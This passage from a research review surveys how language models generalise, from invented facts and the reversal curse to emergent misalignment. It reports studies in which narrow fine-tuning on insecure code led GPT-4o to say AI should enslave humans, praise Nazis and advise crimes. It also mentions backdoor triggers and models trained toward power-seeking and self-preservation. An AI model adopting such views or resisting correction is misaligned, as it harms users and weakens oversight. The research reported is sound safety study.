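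Wen and colleagues propose that general and shallow circuits compete for limited space in the model, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which prevail. They tested this by continuing to train a checkpoint on text from stretches that had strengthened either the general or the shallow behaviour in the original run. Both selections made the model's behaviour steadier in the expected direction, whereas the model kept switching when trained on randomly chosen text. This is good evidence that the data matter, although it comes from one small experiment on one test. They did not identify the competing circuits.

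The test with successive answers shows which method a checkpoint uses when "do the arithmetic" and "add one to the last answer" both fit every example in the prompt. The low scores therefore do not mean that a checkpoint had lost an ability. A model that continues the sequence may still be able to subtract, and the stable scores on ordinary mathematics problems suggest that it can.

A checkpoint also did not switch behaviour on all datasets at once. Across checkpoints, accuracy with flipped labels on one film-review dataset had a correlation of only 0.43 with accuracy on another. In an earlier version of the work, Wen and colleagues reported correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 among sentiment datasets, and below 0.1 between sentiment and topic datasets. Accuracies on reworded versions of the same dataset were closely correlated. Correlations were higher for larger models, but a good result on one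 test was still a weak predictor of results on the others.

The tests nevertheless helped predict the effects of later training. The researchers chose a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on many of the tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After both had trained on mathematics, the earlier one scored 36.3 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions and the later one 29.8 per cent. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final pre-trained model. This comparison involves only a few checkpoints from one training run.

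### Quick answers and written working

The puzzles with tempting answers are the most direct test of intuition. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The quick answer is that the ball costs $0.10, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs $0.05. Wen and colleagues made 200 versions of each of three puzzles by changing the numbers and objects:

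| Puzzle | Quick answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two items cost S together, and one costs d more than the other. What does the cheaper one cost? | S − d | (S − d)/2 |
| M machines make M widgets in T minutes. How long do N machines take to make N widgets? | N | T |
| A patch of plants doubles every day and covers a pond in D days. When does it cover half? | D/2 | D − 1 |

OLMo 3 7B mostly gave the quick answer to the first and third puzzles throughout pre-training. OLMo 3 32B began to switch between the quick answer and the right one after enough training, but it did not reliably settle on the right one.

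The new numbers rule out recitation of a stored answer, but they do not prove that the model reasoned through the puzzle, because it could have learned to associate this wording with "subtract, then halve". A version in which the bat simply costs $1.00 would help to distinguish reasoning from this learned pattern, since halving would then give the wrong answer. The three templates do not include such a version.

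The prompts ask for just a number, so the model has to compute the answer in one pass through its layers. The Dallas example shows that a single pass can include more than one step, but the number of layers limits how many. When a model writes a chain of thought, each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. It can write that the ball costs x and the bat x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10, and each line requires only a small calculation. It can also check the quick answer by adding up the prices. Written steps similarly helped small transformers in the parity experiments of Zhou and colleagues.

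A wrong answer on these puzzles therefore shows how a checkpoint tends to answer without written working, not the best it can do. Wen and colleagues did not test the same checkpoints with written working, so their results cannot show how many of the switches it would remove.

A model's written working is also an unreliable record of how it reached an answer. After Claude 3.5 Haiku had answered 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the result. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph showed the two parallel paths instead. This explanation came after the answer, so it could not have affected it. Steps written before an answer can affect it, but they may also just lead to a guess the model was already likely to make. Researchers can test for this by altering a written step and seeing whether the answer changes.

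### Late generalisation in pre-training

Grokking usually requires many passes over a small training set, whereas language models are trained on most of their text only about once. In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) looked for a similar delay in OLMoE, an open language model with seven billion weights. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They then matched groups of passages with similar benchmark questions and recorded when the model began to consistently answer those questions correctly.

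In mathematics, the delay grew for passages that the model learned later:

| Loss on the passages settled at step | Related questions consistently correct from step | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

The model began to generalise on different groups of data at different times, a pattern the researchers call local grokking. OLMoE sends each token through a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. After the loss had settled, the model's choices of experts for different passages became more similar, which suggests that it was replacing separate ways of processing them with shared ones.

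The comparison with grokking is loose. A low loss on a passage does not show that the model has stored it. The researchers note that the loss can settle before the model has seen the passage, because the model has already learned from similar text. Accuracy can also jump long after a steady improvement began, as it did in modular addition. There were only ten checkpoints, and the shortest delay in the table is the gap between the first two.

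Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, measured how many directions a model's internal vectors use. If pᵢ is the share of their variation along direction *i*, the effective number of directions is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally important directions give a value of 4. If one direction accounts for 97 per cent of the variation and the other three for 1 per cent each, the value is about 1.2.

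In the OLMo and Pythia models, this number first fell sharply, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank. The loss fell almost steadily throughout. During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of phrases in the training text. This match peaked near the end of the expansion, then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mainly during the contraction, while accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases.

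The timing fits a move from using short phrases to using information spread over longer passages, but it does not show that the contraction caused the improvement. TriviaQA is also a weak test of generalisation, because a model can answer its questions only if it has learned the facts from its training text. These phases are much slower than the switches Wen and colleagues found between neighbouring checkpoints. OLMo 2 7B also showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training.

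## Teaching a trained model new facts: which consequences it draws

When a large model answers a question correctly, the answer may come from a training document that researchers overlooked. To avoid this problem, researchers write sentences about people, places or words that do not exist and teach them to a trained model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They then ask the model a question whose answer follows from the sentences but is not stated in any of them.

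### How recall builds up and fades

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, added invented facts during pre-training. They took checkpoints of OLMo models with one and seven billion weights and resumed training on the original data, adding short passages about subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, 100 steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different wordings, or only once. The researchers tracked the log probability the model gave the key phrase in three kinds of sentence: one from the passage, a paraphrase of it, and a new sentence that combined information from several parts of the passage.

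Each exposure raised all three, most for the exact sentence and least for the new combination. The gain then faded as training continued on other text. The share of the gain that remained fell by about the same amount each time the number of steps since the last exposure doubled. Exact repeats produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the gains from repeats faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two kinds of gain were at a similar level.

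Chang and colleagues think this explains why models often lack rare facts. Suppose a gain disappears completely after 1,000 steps. A fact that recurs every 200 steps builds on what remains from its last appearance, while one that recurs every 2,000 steps starts from nothing each time, however long training lasts. The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but checkpoints from late in pre-training gained no more than earlier ones. More data may therefore help because more facts recur often enough, not because the model learns faster.

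The gain on combined sentences is weak evidence that the models drew conclusions, because a passage about a Martian government could make words about Mars and politics more likely in any sentence that mentions that government. A stricter test requires the model to give one particular answer when many are equally plausible.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented celebrities. One sentence said that Daphne Barrington was the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities the name always came before the description, and for others always after it. Each of the 30 facts in a group appeared in 30 wordings. A third group appeared in both orders, to show the model that such facts are reversible. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave these results on new questions:

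| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, models of four sizes assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Changing the training settings or using far more data did not help. But when the sentence was in the prompt, models could reverse it easily.

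Real facts show a weaker version of the effect. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79 per cent of 1,000 celebrities. When Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents' names and asked for the famous child, it succeeded 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not identify her son when given her name. This comparison is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data, and GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals. However, Llama models that had not been trained to withhold such information showed the same asymmetry.

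The result arises because next-token prediction trains a model to predict each token only from the text before it. In the sentence about Daphne Barrington, her name comes before the film title, so the loss measures how well the model predicts the title after the name. No part of the loss depends on predicting the name from the title, so gradient descent does not push the model to learn that link.

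Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove this for a simplified one-layer transformer. When the input is a person s and a relation r, the score of a possible answer y is

½ × (weight from s to y) + ½ × (weight from r to y)

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the weight from Alice to Bob. Answering "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on the weight from Bob to Alice, which ends up no larger than the weight from Bob to any other candidate.

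### Supplying the missing direction

If this explanation is right, training a model to predict names from descriptions should help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, did this by also training on each text backwards, keeping names intact. Another remedy is to blank out words and train the model to restore them from the text on both sides. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0 per cent for Llama.

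Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated what such training stores. They compared models that attend to both sides of a blank with left-to-right models that first receive a copy of the sentence with blanks and then predict the full sentence. The models saw most facts in both orders but the test facts in only one. These are the accuracies on reversed questions:

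| Facts | Attention to both sides | Left-to-right, with blanked copy | Either, if the name is never blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, the models succeeded only if training had made them predict the missing name. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the internal vectors for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. A linear probe could not reliably distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step to some other fact. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

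The evidence from the vectors is weaker than the evidence from the blanks. The vectors come from the point where the model is about to answer, and the two questions have different answers, so their vectors would probably be some distance apart even if both questions drew on a shared entry. A linear probe could also miss a nonlinear connection.

Ma and colleagues tried to avoid showing the model the reverse fact. Their "identity bridge" adds statements that are true of everyone, such as "The name of Bob is Bob". In the one-layer model, these require a weight from each person to themselves. Gradient descent tends towards the table of weights with the lowest nuclear norm, which is low when the table's rows have similar patterns.

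A simplified case with one couple shows why this helps. Suppose every weight the training data require must equal 1. Without identity statements, only the weight from Alice to Bob is required, and the norm is lowest when the other three are 0. With identity statements, the weights from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob must also be 1. The norm is then 2.24 if the weight from Bob to Alice is 0, and 2 if it is 1, so gradient descent favours learning the link from Bob to Alice.

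The method raised accuracy on reversed questions from zero to about 50 per cent in a Llama model with one billion weights, fine-tuned on 100 invented couples. The plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. The method required "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which describes her husband, Bob, without naming him and links that description to Alice. Accuracy was almost 100 per cent when the names were single-token numbers, but 10 per cent for names of three tokens. The model also learned a competing shortcut of repeating the name in the question, so it answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

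With the identity bridge, a left-to-right model can answer a reversed question it was not trained on. The method is less general than its name suggests, because someone has to know which relation people will ask about in reverse and write an extra statement for each couple.

### Cities and functions from scattered examples

Models draw other consequences much more easily. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with code names. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the coded place, and the researchers added noise to the distances. No single example was enough to identify City 50337 as Paris. When asked directly which city a code stood for, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. They also distinguished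 a typical food of the place from those of neighbouring countries 57 per cent of the time.

This is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts that it learned in training and that are absent from the prompt. The models answered without writing any intermediate steps.

In a second task, the models learned 19 simple functions from examples that each gave one input and its output. An example might show only that a function with a meaningless name turns 19 into 6. Afterwards they could often write the function's definition, in this case "divide by 3 and round down". They could also work backwards from an output to an input, although training had shown only the forward direction. They did well on functions with unusual constants, such as x + 883, but struggled with ones that both multiplied and added.

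A third task required the models to combine many examples. Each training example showed a single flip of a biased coin, and it takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time with 90 per cent confidence. In 22 of 24 cases, the probabilities that the trained models gave to the two biases showed which coin they had trained on, but the models' direct answers about the coins were often wrong.

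Two differences from the celebrity experiment probably explain the better results in the city task. First, thousands of examples support the same conclusion. Second, the model lowers its training loss by drawing that conclusion. If it comes to process "City 50337" much as it processes "Paris", its loss falls on all the distances at once, so the gradients of these examples point in similar directions. With the celebrities, a link from the film title back to Daphne Barrington would not lower the loss on any training example.

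The models also already had the knowledge needed for the last step, because they had learned in pre-training where Paris is, what people eat there and how to invert an addition. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse did not apply to their functions because these were simple and the models had learned about inversion in pre-training. Pre-training gives no such help with a new link between an invented name and an invented film. Most of the questions about cities also began with the code name, as the training examples did, so they did not require a reversal. But the order of the questions cannot be the whole explanation, since the models sometimes correctly gave the code name for a described function.

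### The same facts in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. They scored the model by which of several answers it assigned the highest probability.

The model almost always answered the celebrity reversals correctly when the documents were in its prompt, but rarely did after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it tended to produce names it had been trained to produce, regardless of the question. Putting the documents in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning for invented comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Nonsense words may make long prompts harder for the model to use, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense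 also lowered accuracy when the documents were in the prompt.

The researchers also tested deductions, such as inferring from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning on such statements brought accuracy somewhat above chance, perhaps because word associations alone sometimes suggest the right conclusion. Accuracy was much higher when the statements were in the prompt.

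Putting a fact in the prompt has an advantage over fine-tuning because the model can still access the original sentence when it processes the question. Attention can match the film title in the question to the same title in the sentence and retrieve the name beside it. After fine-tuning, the model no longer has the sentence, only the weight changes that training on it produced.

Lampinen and colleagues used this advantage to improve fine-tuning. They had a model rephrase and reverse each training sentence, and work out what followed from each document together with the others. Adding these inferences to the training data raised accuracy on the celebrity reversals to about the level reached with the prompt. In many tests on a larger set of facts about invented categories, fine-tuning on the expanded data did better than the prompt. The added sentences contained only information that the documents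 already implied, but they made it easier for the model to use.

In the same experiments, ordinary fine-tuning produced some correct reversals when facts about the categories supported one another. For example, if the training data include "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings", the second fact gives the model another way to infer that eagles are birds. When the documents stated only one fact about a category, even the prompt helped the model very little in working out what followed from that fact.

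In-context learning also did worse than fine-tuning in experiments by Treutlein and colleagues. GPT-3.5 had to find a hidden city or function from up to 200 examples in its prompt, without writing out any reasoning, whereas fine-tuning used thousands of examples. Estimating a location from many distances takes much more calculation than reversing a sentence in the prompt, and fine-tuning can spread that calculation over many updates.

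The gap between fine-tuning on a text and putting it in the prompt depends partly on the weights from which fine-tuning starts. In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) first trained a small Llama model so that a single gradient step on a text would have an effect similar to putting that text in the prompt. On questions about short passages, accuracy after one step rose from 47.3 to 58.6 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent when the passage was in the prompt. When the step changed only a small set of added weights, accuracy reached 72.0 per cent. Accuracy on reversals also improved substantially, but remained lower than on questions in the trained direction.

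### Written reasoning as a way to use stored facts

Adding inferences to the training data requires someone to anticipate which ones will matter. A model could instead work them out when it receives a question, by writing relevant facts into its chain of thought. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. They first fine-tuned it on invented facts, then showed it a few examples of useful reasoning about such facts, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers.

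The facts described invented categories and their properties. The model did about as well on deductions that combined two facts as a model with all the documents in its prompt. Once the model has written down the first fact, it can look up the second in a new forward pass, so it does not need the extra copy of the facts in later layers that small transformers trained from scratch relied on.

The researchers had also included a second set of categories in the fine-tuning data, but did not use it to teach reasoning. The model reasoned about this set almost as well as about the first. A comparison model trained on worked inferences about the first set did no better on the second set than a model given ordinary fine-tuning. The first model had therefore learned a way of using stored facts that carried over to facts outside its reasoning training. However, the two sets were similar, with the same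 number of levels and branches and somewhat different properties.

Strict reversals, in which no other fact leads to the answer, remained difficult. On the invented celebrities, ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. Written reasoning sometimes succeeded, but its accuracy on a single attempt was low and well below that of the prompt. In one success, the model was asked about a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It listed celebrities one by one, recalled what each had done and rejected those who did not fit.

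This method replaces one reversed question with many questions in the trained direction. It works only if the model happens to generate the right name and reproduces that person's description correctly. Chaudhry and colleagues had to add training examples in which the model produced random names from the set, so that it could generate them at all. The set also had only 120 names, and searching through everyone who has directed a film would take much longer.

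Written reasoning helps even when a question needs only one fact and no reversal. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions was 26.2 per cent with the repeated phrase, compared with 20.6 per cent without reasoning. The extra tokens gave the model more computation before it answered, but the benefit shrank when the repetitions were very long.

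Real reasoning helped more than this filler, largely because the model wrote down related facts. When the researchers extracted these facts, removed any statement of the answer and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off, most of the benefit remained. The model sometimes invented related facts, and its answers were wrong more often when it did. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, models do not use reasoning to recall facts as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning can improve this.

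### Storing a fact or retrieving it

These gains suggest that many factual errors are failures of retrieval. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the text leading up to each one. They counted a fact as stored if the model could then supply it without written reasoning, and as recalled if the model could also give it in answer to two direct and two reversed questions without that text.

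By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without written reasoning. Across models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled. The definitions somewhat widen the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions.

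Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when the models had to produce the answer, but not when they chose it from a list. Calderon and colleagues take this as a sign that the reversal curse is also a failure of recall. But a list gives the model the missing name, so it can answer using only the link it learned in training. If the question is who directed a film, it can check what each person on the list directed. The fine-tuned model of Lampinen and colleagues also chose between fixed answers, but it failed. The options were not in its prompt, so it could not check them in this way.

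For strict reversals, the failure begins with how training stores the fact. The model learns to get from the name to the description, but not comparably well from the description to the name. The weights still contain the information, and a list of options or a search through candidates can make it usable. With deductions and rarely mentioned facts, the problem is more often retrieval, because the model often answers correctly, with no change to its weights, once it has written down the facts that lead to the answer.

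## Teaching a trained model a narrow behaviour: how far it spreads

The consequences that models drew from invented facts followed logically from the training sentences. Fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour can also change a model's answers to questions logically unrelated to the training examples, in ways its trainers did not intend or expect.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment pointing it out. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets everyone on the computer change the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of held-out requests.

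The researchers then asked eight questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world and how to make money quickly. About 20 per cent of the answers were harmful, whereas the original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers. The harmful answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and recommendations to commit crimes. The rate of harmful answers was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human values or the developers' intentions.

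Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The model learned to write the same flawed code whether or not the user had asked for it, so the code alone cannot explain the harmful answers. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the intent implied by the training answers, since flawed code helps a teacher who asked for it but harms someone who wanted a working program.

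The model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training. Models that had never received safety training also showed the effect.

Narrow training can also spread in harmless ways. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues report that a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to act in general as if it were from the nineteenth century (recounted in Terry, 2026, *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*). They also describe backdoors that models can acquire by generalising from their training data. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains some trigger.

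### One change that fits every example

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character, or persona, that the model already represents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could lead from insecure code to harmful advice. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write flawed code, so a shift towards that character lowers the loss on all 6,000 examples. Every example therefore pushes the model towards it, just as every example updates the shared feature in the linear model with shared and private features. The character also behaves badly in other situations,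 but the training data contain no ordinary conversations in which this would raise the loss.

This account fits the experiment in which users asked for insecure code. A helpful assistant would already comply with that request, so a change of character would lower the loss much less. The account also fits results from mixed data, where each correct answer pushes the model away from a malicious character. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared once about 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only once about 75 per cent was wrong.

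A model could also fit the training data by writing insecure code and leaving everything else unchanged. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite earlier work that found training reaches this narrow solution less easily than a broad one, in which the model also becomes harmful elsewhere. They looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during fine-tuning on risky financial advice. No run fitted the data as well while causing much less harm outside financial advice. They tried this on only one model and one dataset, and other methods might succeed.

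### Characters that existed before fine-tuning

To look for such characters, Wang and colleagues fitted a sparse autoencoder to GPT-4o's internal vectors on text from its pre-training data. They compared the activity of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, then tested the features that had increased most. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model's internal vectors, a method called steering, produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' vectors suppressed such answers.

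Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made 17 to 35 per cent of these models' answers misaligned. In a version of Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned only on good advice, steering with a single feature raised the rate to 62 per cent. Only a fifth of the features they selected worked this way, but randomly chosen ones had almost no effect.

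They then searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated these features, and found many stories and posts about villains, domination and coercion. They used these documents as a substitute for the models' pre-training data, which are secret. Strong activation does not prove that such documents taught the models these features.

Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that also gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. The rate reached 10.4 per cent, with fewer incoherent answers, after fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same documents. It was 4.0 per cent when the questions and answers were based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role, which a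 villainous answer in the assistant's place would do more directly than a story about a villain.

However, Zhang and colleagues did cause broad misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written answers from an online chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers had a larger effect than the most upvoted ones, but both had some. The model adopting a malicious character does not readily explain why good chemistry answers would make it more harmful. The fine-tuning may also have weakened the model's earlier safety training.

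### Harm that fades with distance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models gave harmful answers less often on questions further from the training data. If fine-tuning had turned the assistant into a generally evil character, harmful answers should have appeared on all kinds of questions. The researchers measured distance before fine-tuning, by comparing the model's internal vector for each question with the average vector for the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, at the layer where the relationship was strongest. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent relationship.

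The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also compared the internal directions that separated misaligned answers from others. In one model, the directions from medical and financial training were similar, but those from medical training and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the medical direction from the medical model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction from it raised them to 15.3 per cent.

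These results are evidence against the idea that a single evil character explains every case. They are compatible with several characters, or with one whose influence depends on the context. Wang and colleagues had also found that different datasets activated different mixtures of features, and that datasets of obviously wrong advice activated more of the features for sarcasm. Betley and colleagues saw more harmful answers when they asked the model to reply in the form of code, as in training.

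Interpolation would also produce a gradual decline with distance. But the relevant distances are between the model's internal vectors, and pre-training largely determined which questions are close together by that measure. Two questions can therefore have similar vectors even if they share few words and a person would assign them to different subjects.

Superficial properties of the data can distort these experiments. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of a model's misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery, but traces most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then align them again.

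### When a behaviour stays in its context

Some learned behaviours hardly spread at all. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a model has a default persona that it uses when given no special instructions and that influences the other characters it plays. If so, training that changes the default persona should affect the model's behaviour everywhere, while training under a very different persona should mostly affect its behaviour under that persona.

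To test this, they taught two models four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. This produced 120 fine-tuned models. For each one, they calculated

narrowness = rate of the behaviour under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Before fine-tuning, they also measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal vectors from their default values. Larger distances correlated with narrower behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

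An intervention gave stronger evidence. The researchers first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. When they then taught it to flatter users under that prompt, the narrowness was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26.0 without the first step. For goblins, it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. Matching the playful prompt to other characters reduced narrowness less in every case. Closeness to the default seems to help a behaviour spread, but the vectors reflect any difference in how the model processes two prompts, not just differences of character.

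### Attempts to predict the spread

An explanation chosen after seeing the result can make almost any spread look natural. In one experiment, one copy of a model learned to name favourite sports teams from the American South, and another learned to name teams from coastal states, each from about 100 examples. Before seeing the results, Terry predicted that the southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

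Both copies changed their answers to nine political questions, but in similar ways and without a clear lean. Each sometimes rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the original model had been almost certain to answer 9. When Terry asked for reasons, some replies contradicted the rating or made no sense. The training may have taught the models to state opinions, which the original model tended to avoid, or just made their answers noisier. A changed answer in a distant subject therefore doesn't alone show that an association has spread.

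Predictions are more successful when researchers already know how the behaviour spreads in other models. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models, including one that is not a transformer, to give unsafe or flattering answers in one domain and measured the same behaviour in others. For each pair of domains, the results roughly followed

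Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Suppose α is −0.8 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to half of the medical questions would then do so on 21 per cent of questions in the new domain. At 90 per cent on medical questions, the figure would be 49 per cent.

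The researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. Its predictions typically explained 67 per cent of the variation for unsafe answers and 94 per cent for flattery. The line did not fit every model, however. After training on unsafe advice about extreme sports, the slope β for medical questions was 0.16 in OLMo 3 7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the others.

Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so less spread came with weaker learning of the intended behaviour. Training only some layers could change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues measured how unsafe medical advice spread to do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 if they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. For flattery, the choice of layers made little difference.

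It is harder to predict which *other* traits will change. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three models on 50 example answers for each of 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and care for the user. They measured the effect of each run on all the other traits and compared it with several forecasts:

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the measured changes |
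|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training that model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Judgement of Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data aimed at no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' forecasts about themselves | 0.24 |
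| The effect in the opposite direction, from the second trait to the first | 0.18 |

The best forecast required running the same experiment on other models. The third forecast used no information about which trait the researchers were training, but it did as well as the forecast based on the system prompt. Much of the change was therefore a general drift, not specific to the trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this drift closely matched the difference between the model and its version from before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some of what looks like the spread of a new trait in that model may therefore be a partial loss of post-training.

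Some effects were the opposite of what one would expect from human psychology. Training for cooperation made the models less agreeable and less caring towards users, and more willing to help with harmful requests. Training a model to claim that it was sentient made it more inclined to preserve itself.

Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona account points in the right direction but leaves much unexplained, including why reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on example answers had different side effects for the same traits. They ran each combination only once. Their example answers also inevitably expressed more than one trait, so part of the measured spread may have come directly from the data.

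### Old associations in new places

Memorised code examples cannot explain a model's harmful answers about boredom or marriage, so the effects of these small updates reach beyond the training examples. But the model need not have learned a new rule. Steering produced similar answers in models that had never trained on the harmful examples, so those models could already generate such answers. The bird-name result may have a similar explanation. Old bird names and old-fashioned views occur together in old books, so an update that makes the names more likely could easily make the views more likely too.

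This resembles the experiment in which a model linked "City 50337" to Paris and could then use what it had already learned about Paris. It differs from modular addition, where a network that started with random weights had to learn the method during training.

A behaviour that no prompt or steering could produce in the original model would be stronger evidence of a new ability. The sparse autoencoders in these studies are poorly suited to finding one, because researchers fitted them before the harmful fine-tuning and they can describe only features that already existed. The starting weights also affect the outcome, since the same insecure code had different effects on the checkpoints Wen and colleagues tested.

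## Reinforcement learning: new skills or better use of old ones

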